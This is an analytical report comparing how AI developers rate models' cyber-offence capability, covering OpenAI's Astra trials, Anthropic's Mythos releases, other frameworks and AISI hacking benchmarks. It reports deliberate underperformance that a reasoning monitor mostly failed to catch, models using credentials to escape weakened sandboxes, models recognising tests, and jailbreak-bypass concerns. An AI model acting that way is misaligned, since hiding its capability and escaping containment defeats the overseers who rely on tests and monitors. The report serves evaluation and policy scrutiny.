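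The expert-run trials are more directly relevant to the threshold. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could intervene for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra could split the work among up to 64 copies. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that their build lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI says opening a single HTML file in the browser was enough for the attack to escape the sandbox and run commands on the computer. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system.

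These trials demonstrate most of what the zero-day test for Critical requires. The main doubt is whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. A strict reader might also object that the experts spotted the missing protections and sent Astra back to work, although they did not tell it how to get past them.

Irregular tested a wider range of targets, using 226 challenges in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of these zero-days let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database service. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

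Whether Astra meets the threshold therefore depends on the meaning of "hardened", which OpenAI has not defined. Astra qualifies if the word covers a current browser with its normal protections, but appears not to have met the zero-day test if it means the targets on which Irregular saw no success.

A model can also reach Critical by devising novel attacks from a high-level goal, but the evidence on this test is more indirect. Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. In every uninterrupted run, it later completed the hardest simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). However, Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave it extra access.

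On balance, the Critical rating is better supported than the first High rating was. OpenAI had working attacks on real products to support the Critical rating, whereas it gave the first High rating only because it could not rule that level out. Its tests also set a lower bound on what Astra can do. The Critical rating still depends on the judgement that success against a few hard targets means success against many.

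Low ratings may soon be harder to trust than high ones. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it would underperform without them. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect deliberate underperformance.

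### What happened to the promised halt

The 2025 framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified suitable safeguards. In August and September 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its work on Astra but never all of it:

- After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. The intrusion prompted this pause, although Astra had played no part in it.
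- On 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical, it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. Training and tests that met them continued.
- On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while OpenAI carried on with smaller ones.
- On 28 August, it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, and two days later it released the model.

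Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on when Astra reached Critical. If it did so on 1 September, the new safeguards were already in place and there was little left to halt. But OpenAI had treated earlier models as High when it could not rule that level out. Under the same practice, the commitment would have applied from 7 August, and OpenAI carried out only a partial halt.

OpenAI can fairly reply that the commitment is meant to prevent unsafe development, and that it stopped the work that lacked adequate controls. It described those controls, which included isolated test environments, encrypted model parameters and restricted network access, but a list of measures is not quite the standard that OpenAI promised in its framework. OpenAI decided which work was safe enough to continue, and outsiders had no published requirement to check that decision against.

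After Astra's release, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for the second time in three months. The pause began in late September, after further incidents with the company's agents. Training resumed in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider.

The speed of Astra's release would have surprised readers of the December coverage, in which Axios described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. That description is closer to OpenAI's 2023 rules than to the 2025 framework, which lets the company release a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explained that Astra's public version was limited at launch to defensive tasks, such as checking code for flaws, and could not be used to create exploits.

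### The marketing objection

OpenAI has often warned about its products while promoting them, and calling a product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. It used the December post to promote Aardvark, its tool for finding security flaws, and to announce a special-access programme for defenders. In November 2026 it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber* as "a major leap in security research" while rating it Critical. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, continues "releases it anyway".

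Events in November strengthen the charge. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. Two weeks later it put GPT-6.2, which has comparable capabilities, on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. It is fair to ask what had changed if the danger justified the restriction.

OpenAI relies on safeguards to address this risk. By default, GPT-6.2 refuses more of the riskier security requests, so an ordinary customer cannot freely use everything the model can do. This protection depends on how hard the refusals are to get around. In early tests, the GPT-6.2 models were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. OpenAI then adjusted the limits on what the models refuse, Infobae reported.

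The best reply to the charge that the ratings are marketing is that they have had drawbacks for OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and admitted that GPT-6.2 is less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security. Information about the size of these drawbacks comes mainly from OpenAI, but customers can see for themselves when their work is blocked.

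Outsiders have also confirmed some of the abilities. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). These fixes are stronger evidence than an OpenAI blog post, where the company could exaggerate, because Mozilla would have no reason to repair flaws that did not exist.

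A warning can help sales and still be correct. The charge of marketing is strongest where only OpenAI has the evidence, as with the jump from 27% to 76% and the precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex. It is much weaker against the claim that Astra can find and exploit serious flaws. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to rate a model low as well as high, because a high rating advertises the model but brings safeguards that delay the release and annoy customers. The incentive to rate low is more worrying, because underrating a model is the worse mistake.

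## How other developers rate cyber risk, and whether the ratings can be compared

OpenAI is unusual in giving each leading model a named cyber level. Anthropic publishes cyber test results without assigning a level. Google DeepMind has a critical level with warnings below it, and Meta has defined "high" and "critical" in its own way. Readers therefore cannot tell from ratings alone whether Anthropic's Mythos is more dangerous than OpenAI's Astra.

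### Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its main policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
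- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- The model can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically because of automated research.

None of them concerns cyberattacks. The 2024 and 2025 versions listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, but didn't set a threshold for it either.

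The most likely explanation is Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, which gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Even a very costly cyberattack would normally fall short of that. It could more plausibly meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because economic damage alone can satisfy it. The two companies may therefore agree on what a model can do but disagree about whether that capability belongs in a policy on catastrophes.

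Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers for evaluating cyber-offence capabilities. Anthropic wrote the framework because California requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

Its reports on new models reflect this division. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) summarised the risks from weapons, automated research and misalignment under the heading of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and put cyber tests under a separate heading. For biology, Anthropic stated which threshold the model had reached and which it had not. For cyber, it wrote that the model had the strongest overall capabilities of any it had released and beat Claude Opus 5 on almost every test, but the summary did not assign the model a level.

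The policy sets no threshold for a model that hacks on a criminal's instructions, but cyber incidents can still affect a judgement under it, because a model hacking against its developer's wishes counts as evidence about misalignment. In the same system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recently disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cyber tests.

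### How Anthropic restricted Mythos without a threshold

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's system card described a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks and reported tests of cybersecurity skills alongside those required by the company's policies. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold that could have forced the restriction, so Anthropic made the decision at its own discretion.

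Anthropic explained its reasoning for this class of model when it released the successor in June. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage" without safeguards. Anthropic therefore released the model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to everyone and, as a safeguard, passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went first to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, a programme run with the US government. The group had already received Mythos Preview through the same programme.

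Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is close to what OpenAI does with a model rated High or Critical. Both companies found a capability that could do serious harm, and both restricted part of it to vetted customers. But OpenAI had described the capability in advance, so outsiders can at least check whether it followed its own rule. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without violating the thresholds in its policy.

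Anthropic restricts cyber work by task rather than by model. Any user may have Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit writing and routes them to Claude Opus 4.8. Organisations that need the full abilities can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos without individual vetting, but only through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs.

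Allowing some tasks and blocking others lets more people use a strong model for defence, but it depends on software that can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and called the new safeguards equally robust. If they are, most of the blocks that were eliminated had been false alarms. Customers can see whether Fable blocks them less often, but they cannot easily check whether attackers get through more often.

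Anthropic has also delayed a model on cyber grounds. On 30 November 2026, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was using the time to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic had earlier changed its policy to make explicit that it could pause whenever it saw fit, according to its history of the document (Anthropic, 2026). The company can therefore be cautious without a threshold, but its caution depends on what its leaders think at the time.

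Those leaders are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Together they approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, and any release or development plans that follow from them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The board and the trust must also approve if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the world risky anyway. OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax safeguards after a competitor's release has no such extra step.

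### Google's warnings and its actual threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places cyber under "misuse", along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". That wording concerns help to people, whereas an earlier version had a second cyber level for models that could attack by themselves, which Google dropped.

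Google cannot directly observe whether a model has reached the Critical Capability Level, because that would mean giving the model to real attackers and measuring the harm. Instead, it runs early-warning evaluations and sets an alert threshold, a result at which the model may be approaching that level. In a hypothetical case, Google might set the threshold at eight solved challenges out of ten. A model that solved nine would trigger a fuller assessment, from which Google might conclude that real attackers would gain little because the model still had trouble navigating large networks. The model would have passed the alert threshold without reaching the Critical Capability Level.

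In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached its cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Three months later, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. Neither company could still rely on its tests for reassurance. The public ratings differed partly because Google reported its model as below the critical level despite this doubt, while OpenAI treated its model as having reached High.

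In April 2026 Google added another kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains to identify less extreme risks sooner (Google DeepMind, 2025, later updated). The newsletter frontierrisk explains in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that a model reaches a tracked level when the risk is significant but still below critical. Google then carries out an assessment and adds proportionate safeguards. Unlike an alert threshold, which is a test result that may point to a danger, a tracked level describes a lesser danger that the model actually poses.

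The same update raised Google's security standard for misuse risks. It builds on the second of the security levels that RAND, a US research organisation, devised for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Google adds measures against dishonest staff and well-funded non-state groups. Google also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, so stronger protection doesn't necessarily mean that a model has crossed that threshold.

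### Meta, xAI and a Chinese framework

Meta's framework of February 2025 based its ratings on the disasters a model could enable rather than on its abilities. It listed three cyber outcomes. The first was the automated, complete takeover of a company network protected according to best practice. The second was the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could repair them. The third was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. If a model would "uniquely enable" a route to one of these outcomes and Meta could not reduce the risk, the model was rated critical and Meta would stop developing it. A model that gave significant help without fully enabling the outcome was rated high, and Meta would not release it.

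The words "high" and "critical" mean different things at different companies. OpenAI has released several models it rated High, whereas Meta's 2025 rules barred the release of a model rated high until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta rated the risk that remained after safeguards, as OpenAI had under its 2023 rules.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, relied mainly on a measure of safeguards in its framework of August 2025. It aimed for its systems to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with attacks that could cause mass harm. That is a limit on how often the model helps, and a very capable model could meet it by refusing. xAI also ran capability tests, and judged that Grok 4 was below a human professional at complete cyberattacks.

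Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety company, published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a yellow line and suspend development or release if it crosses a red line. The laboratory then tested models from several countries and found that none had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. Models have advanced so much since then that this finding is of little use for judging those of late 2026.

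The table dates each text because developers often rewrite these policies. Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026. The Meta, xAI and Shanghai framework texts are from 2025 and may have changed since.

| Policy | Cyber threshold | Help to people or action without them | Who decides | What crossing it triggers | Stated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None in the main policy; tiers in the separate compliance framework | Not defined in the main policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nothing automatic in the main policy; Anthropic restricts models at its discretion | Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) rediscovered 89.6% of a set of published flaws |
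| Google DeepMind, September 2025 wording; framework updated April 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Help to people | Internal safety and compliance councils | Stronger security, and a safety case before general release | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) reached the alert threshold but not the critical level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Critical: uniquely enables one of three cyber disasters. High: gives significant help towards one | Both; two of the three disasters are automated attacks | Senior managers | High: no release. Critical: development stops | Llama 4 (April 2025) had no plausible route to a catastrophic cyber outcome |
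| xAI, August 2025 | Answers one in 20 or more restricted requests | Help to people | Staff responsible for each risk | Safeguards fall short of the standard for release | Grok 4 (2025) was below a human professional at complete attacks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Yellow line for early warning, red line for intolerable risk | Depends on the threat scenario | The developer that adopts the framework | Yellow: stronger safeguards. Red: development or release suspended | No tested model crossed the yellow line for cyber (July 2025) |

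### One finding under six policies

A hypothetical test result shows how much a risk rating depends on its wording. A developer switches off a model's safeguards and tells it to take over a simulated company network that has up-to-date software, two-factor authentication and intrusion monitoring. The model gains control of the whole network in six of ten attempts, without human help and using only known techniques. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in AISI's hardest simulation.

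**OpenAI** would probably rate the model High, because it automated an operation from start to finish against a reasonably hardened target. OpenAI's examples for the matching tier of its legal framework include long stealthy campaigns, short aggressive ones, and enough consistency to increase the damage or avoid discovery. Six successes in ten would fit the consistency example better than a single lucky run. The result alone would not make the model Critical, since the techniques were known and the strategy was presumably not novel. If the model had devised a new way in, the same six successes might justify a Critical rating.

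**Anthropic** has no cyber threshold in its main policy. Staff would have to place this model's result in one of the tiers of the compliance framework, and might restrict the model as they did Mythos Preview. If the model had hidden from the monitoring tools, the result could also matter for the misalignment threshold, which refers to a capacity for subterfuge. But that threshold also requires that people rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, and a test on a simulated network cannot show whether they do.

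**Google DeepMind** would need to know which attackers the model helps. A professional gang might already be able to take over such a network, in which case the model would only save it time. If thousands of novices could now do the same, the expected harm would be much greater. The result should trigger a full assessment, but a takeover without human help does not by itself meet Google's threshold.

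**Meta** described almost exactly this attack in its 2025 framework. But read literally, the critical rating depends on whether the model "uniquely" enables the attack. If a competitor had already released a model that could do the same, Meta could argue that its own model didn't meet this condition. A developer might therefore have to stop development only if it was the first to reach the ability.

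**xAI** could not use the test to check its one-in-20 limit, because the test ran with safeguards off. It would have to rerun it with safeguards on and count how often the model agreed to help with a restricted attack.

Under the Shanghai framework, developers consider the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the model's capability together. The simulation provides evidence only about capability, so a developer would still have to work out who might use the model and against which targets.

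Small changes to the invented case would change some of these answers but not others. If a person had to choose the next machine at each stage, the case would no longer meet OpenAI's test for automated operations, but Google's assessment might hardly change, since a person with the model could still do the same damage. If the developer added refusals that stopped 99% of harmful requests, the model might satisfy xAI's rule and get a lower rating from Meta, but OpenAI would still rate it High. If the network were poorly protected, the case would no longer match Meta's description, and OpenAI would have to decide what counts as "reasonably hardened".

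### What stands in the way of comparison

Developers set different thresholds for catastrophic harm and measure a model's contribution from different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in about 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The starting point against which a model is measured can also move. IT Brief New Zealand describes an example from Anthropic about Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that identified the flaw before then would have greatly helped attackers, but one that identifies it now gives them nothing, because ordinary scanners can do so. If models are measured against today's tools, a model's contribution shrinks as other tools improve, whereas it stays the same if they are measured against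 the tools of 2021. A scale with a fixed starting point will therefore give more and more models a high rating, while one with a moving starting point may give none, however much attackers can do.

Developers use different tests. Anthropic's headline figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from its own CVE Rediscovery test, named after the public catalogue of known flaws. The model found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. No OpenAI score on this test is available. Anthropic describes the gain as "10.2%", which is a relative increase. It could also have correctly reported that the share of missed flaws fell by about 44%, from 18.7% to 10.4%.

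The choice of test affects how models compare, even within one company. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in a footnote to its announcement, rated Mythos 5.2 roughly level with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber evaluations. The headline figure alone would suggest that Mythos was clearly ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the same tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which makes their results easier to compare. But OpenAI has already changed its ExploitBench scoring once, and two companies running the same test may still differ in the number of attempts they allow, the tools they give the model or what they count as a success.

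Few outside testers could afford to repeat OpenAI's browser trial, which used dozens of copies of Astra, on every model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, says that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest scores because they depend on internal test software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. It adds that such practices are common across the industry. The scores may well be accurate, but a gap between two companies' models could come from the models or from how much each company spent on testing them.

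Cyber ratings differ in whether they account for safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so they must receive the same rating on a scale of capability, but Fable should receive a lower one on a scale of risk after safeguards. Both approaches are reasonable, but their results can't be compared directly. OpenAI's rating of Astra measures capability, while xAI's refusal rate measures how well a safeguard works.

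Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If one company's model recognises a test and another's does not, identical results may reflect different levels of risk.

Apart from xAI, which sets a limit on answers to restricted requests, no developer publishes a score that automatically puts a model over its main cyber threshold, so the decision rests on judgement. Anthropic dropped fixed tests for its thresholds in 2024 because, it argued, they could miss new risks or set the bar too low. It now says it cannot be highly specific in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

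In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", without saying what higher number would have changed the decision. He was writing about the categories in the Responsible Scaling Policy, mainly biology, and he thinks the decisions are usually good. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like". The objection is stronger for cyber, because the main policy has no cyber threshold to check the judgement against.

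### Attempts at a common scale

Published comparisons have mostly rated developers' policies rather than their models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, first proposed the kind of policy that most developers now have, and has since catalogued the elements these policies share, such as capability thresholds, protection of model parameters and conditions for pausing. One company's threshold may still not be equivalent to another's. In 2025 SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company could score well by describing its procedures clearly and still have a more dangerous model than a company that scored badly.

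The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has published guidance on categories of risk and ways to set thresholds. This has helped developers use similar vocabulary, but each member still chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has made the documents more alike. It names four risks that developers must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses these four in its legal framework, which serves as the public summary that the code requires. The same four appear in a company framework whose versions METR (2025) compared. That framework bases its risk tiers on what the model can do.

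But the code lets developers define their own tiers, provided that the tiers are based on capability, are measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Two companies can meet these conditions with tiers that start and end at quite different levels of capability. If Astra is Critical, it has also reached Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the legal framework, and OpenAI would have to add a fourth tier or use another criterion to decide which risks are acceptable.

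Anthropic has drafted a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. No agreed scale exists, and Anthropic wants developers and governments to describe these failures in consistent terms. It worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners and asked for criticism from academia, industry and government. Under the draft, a jailbreak is severe only if it gives attackers something beyond what is already widely available, or greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources they need. The scale does not rate models, but a shared measure of jailbreaks would still help in comparing their risks, because two equally capable models pose different risks if one is much easier to jailbreak.

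The most widely shared scale in this area is RAND's, which rates how well developers protect their model parameters. Google and Anthropic both refer to it. RAND defined its levels by the kind of attacker a company should be able to keep out, from amateurs to the most capable states, so "level 4" means roughly the same at any company. A cyber scale for models could similarly state which kind of target a model can break into, with how much human help and at what cost.

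### Should there be one scale?

Some of the developers' promises are hard to apply without a way to compare models. Before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor, it must confirm that the competitor's model is High or Critical under OpenAI's thresholds. It cannot look up that rating, because no competitor uses those thresholds.

Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated research, so a competitor's model could be able to break into almost any network without counting as highly capable. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its promises apply.

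A common scale would also make it harder for developers to benefit from lenient wording. A company can now avoid a dangerous-sounding rating by setting a higher threshold, by treating an alert as only a warning, or by having no threshold at all. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and countries to agree on the standards of evidence.

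The same policy contains some of the best arguments against a fixed scale. Anthropic once planned to define the next safety level and its tests before its models reached that level. It dropped this plan because, in its experience, dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It also found lists of required safeguards too rigid. Cyber tests become outdated especially quickly. OpenAI retired its internal capture-the-flag test less than a year after using it to justify a warning, and an international committee would probably have needed longer than that to agree on the test.

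A single rating would also hide differences that matter to defenders. A model that finds zero-days but struggles to navigate a large network threatens software makers more than it threatens the average company. Another model might find no new vulnerabilities but still run ordinary intrusions against thousands of badly protected firms. Ranking the two requires judging which attacks are worse, and a hospital and a browser maker could reasonably disagree about that.

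A capability scale also doesn't measure what a model does without being asked. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This misbehaviour fell even as the models became better at finding flaws. However, the 3.1% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 tends to treat scenarios as possible tests, which may have affected its behaviour.

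These objections apply more to a single rating than to shared measurements. Developers could keep their own thresholds and still publish results from the same tests, using the same number of attempts and the same computing budget, and state clearly which safeguards were off. Outside testers already do some of this. AISI has tested both Astra and the model behind Mythos 5.2, and can run models from different companies through the same simulated network. Its results do not establish how much harm a model will do, but they avoid most of the problems of comparing companies' accounts of their own products.

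## Tests on separate hacking tasks

AISI has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. Its longest record comes from separate hacking tasks in the capture-the-flag style, each of which covers only a small part of an attack.

### How a capture-the-flag test works

In a hypothetical example, a tester wants to know whether a model can get past a badly written login page. The tester sets up a small website on an isolated machine, leaves a flaw in the login code and puts the flag in a file that only the administrator can read. The model gets the site's address, some tools and an instruction to find the flag. It can run commands, read the results and try again until it submits an answer or runs out of tokens. A program then compares the answer with the flag.

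A model's results vary between attempts at the same task, so testers repeat each task and report the average success rate. On AISI's easier tasks, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* averages ten attempts for models up to Claude 4 Opus and five for GPT-5 and later models. An average of 50% can mean that a model always solves half the tasks and never the rest, or that it solves every task half the time. The second kind of model would be more useful to an attacker, who can try again.

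AISI's tasks cover several skills, including reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Irregular and Crystal Peak Security. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the advanced tasks include exploiting errors in how a program handles memory and unpacking disguised malware.

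Each task has one of four grades, based on the experience a person would need to solve it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the numbers for a set of 70 tasks, which AISI selected from its full suite of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones:

| Grade | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, such as a data analyst's, but little security knowledge | 18 |
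| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The grades are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience and expert tasks as needing more than ten years. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* instead put expert tasks at "up to 10 years".

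A task's difficulty grade may also be a poor guide to how hard a model will find it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on challenges involving real software and hardware, grouped by Irregular's own difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. A model that passes an "expert" test therefore may not have a human expert's other skills.

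Even a perfect score on these tasks would leave much of what an intruder does untested. The tasks do not require choosing a victim, deciding which of a thousand machines to attack, or carrying stolen passwords from one part of a network to another. AISI notes that real attacks can chain dozens of steps across many machines and take experts days or weeks.

### From apprentice to expert tasks

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of their attempts at apprentice tasks, according to AISI. By 2025, they succeeded in about 50%. That year AISI also tested the first model that could solve at least one expert task.

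Progress on the expert tasks was faster still. AISI says that no model could complete one before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with other models. The Decoder reported scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. On practitioner tasks, GPT-5.5 reached 99%. Leading models had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

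The difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to show which is better. AISI considered it within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview's own score differs by more than this gap between the two reports. All four expert percentages fit a test of 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that was the design, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72, and both led GPT-5.4 by a much larger margin of at least 17 attempts.

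The apprentice and expert scores also come from different conditions. In the tests of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the practitioner and expert tasks, 20 times the limit for the easier ones. A model with more tokens can try more approaches before it has to stop, so a user who allows fewer tokens might see a success rate below 73%.

Better test software can also raise scores. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model and raised the model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold solved 25% of a set of development tasks with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised scaffold needed to do the same. Some of the apparent progress between model generations may therefore come from testers learning to use the models. Attackers can also improve their scaffolds without waiting for a new model.

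Open-weight models have also improved on these tasks, though they trail the leading models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well at all four grades as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so GLM-5.2 made comparable ability freely available, at least on these tasks.

Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50. Lower cost alone can increase harm, as in the invented case E above. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

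### How AISI measures a time horizon

Percentages become less informative as models approach 100%, and a score on apprentice tasks cannot be compared directly with one on expert tasks. AISI therefore also places its tasks on a single scale, the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method, which works as follows:

1. AISI assigns a length to each task. For more than a third of the tasks, it timed human experts. For the others, it relies on experts' estimates.
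2. It runs a model on the tasks several times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and records the successes.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task. Success usually falls as tasks get longer.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve passes through 80%. That length is the model's time horizon.
5. It repeats this for the most capable models of each period, plots their horizons against their release dates and fits an exponential curve. The slope gives the doubling time.

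AISI took the approach from METR, which developed it for software tasks. In METR's version, the curve in step 3 is S-shaped and can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* controls how steeply success falls. Setting the success rate to 80% gives a horizon of *h* × 0.25^(1/*b*). Suppose that *h* is one hour. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and if *b* is 2, it is 30 minutes. An 80% horizon is therefore much shorter than a 50% horizon for the same model, and nobody should compare one with the other.

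AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable, since a horizon could otherwise rise just because testers used more tokens. But it also leads the tests to understate what models can do. AISI has allowed 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expects that models would improve with even more. Newer models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit probably understates their ability more than that of older models. For users willing to pay for more tokens, progress may therefore be faster than AISI estimates.

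### What the doubling times mean

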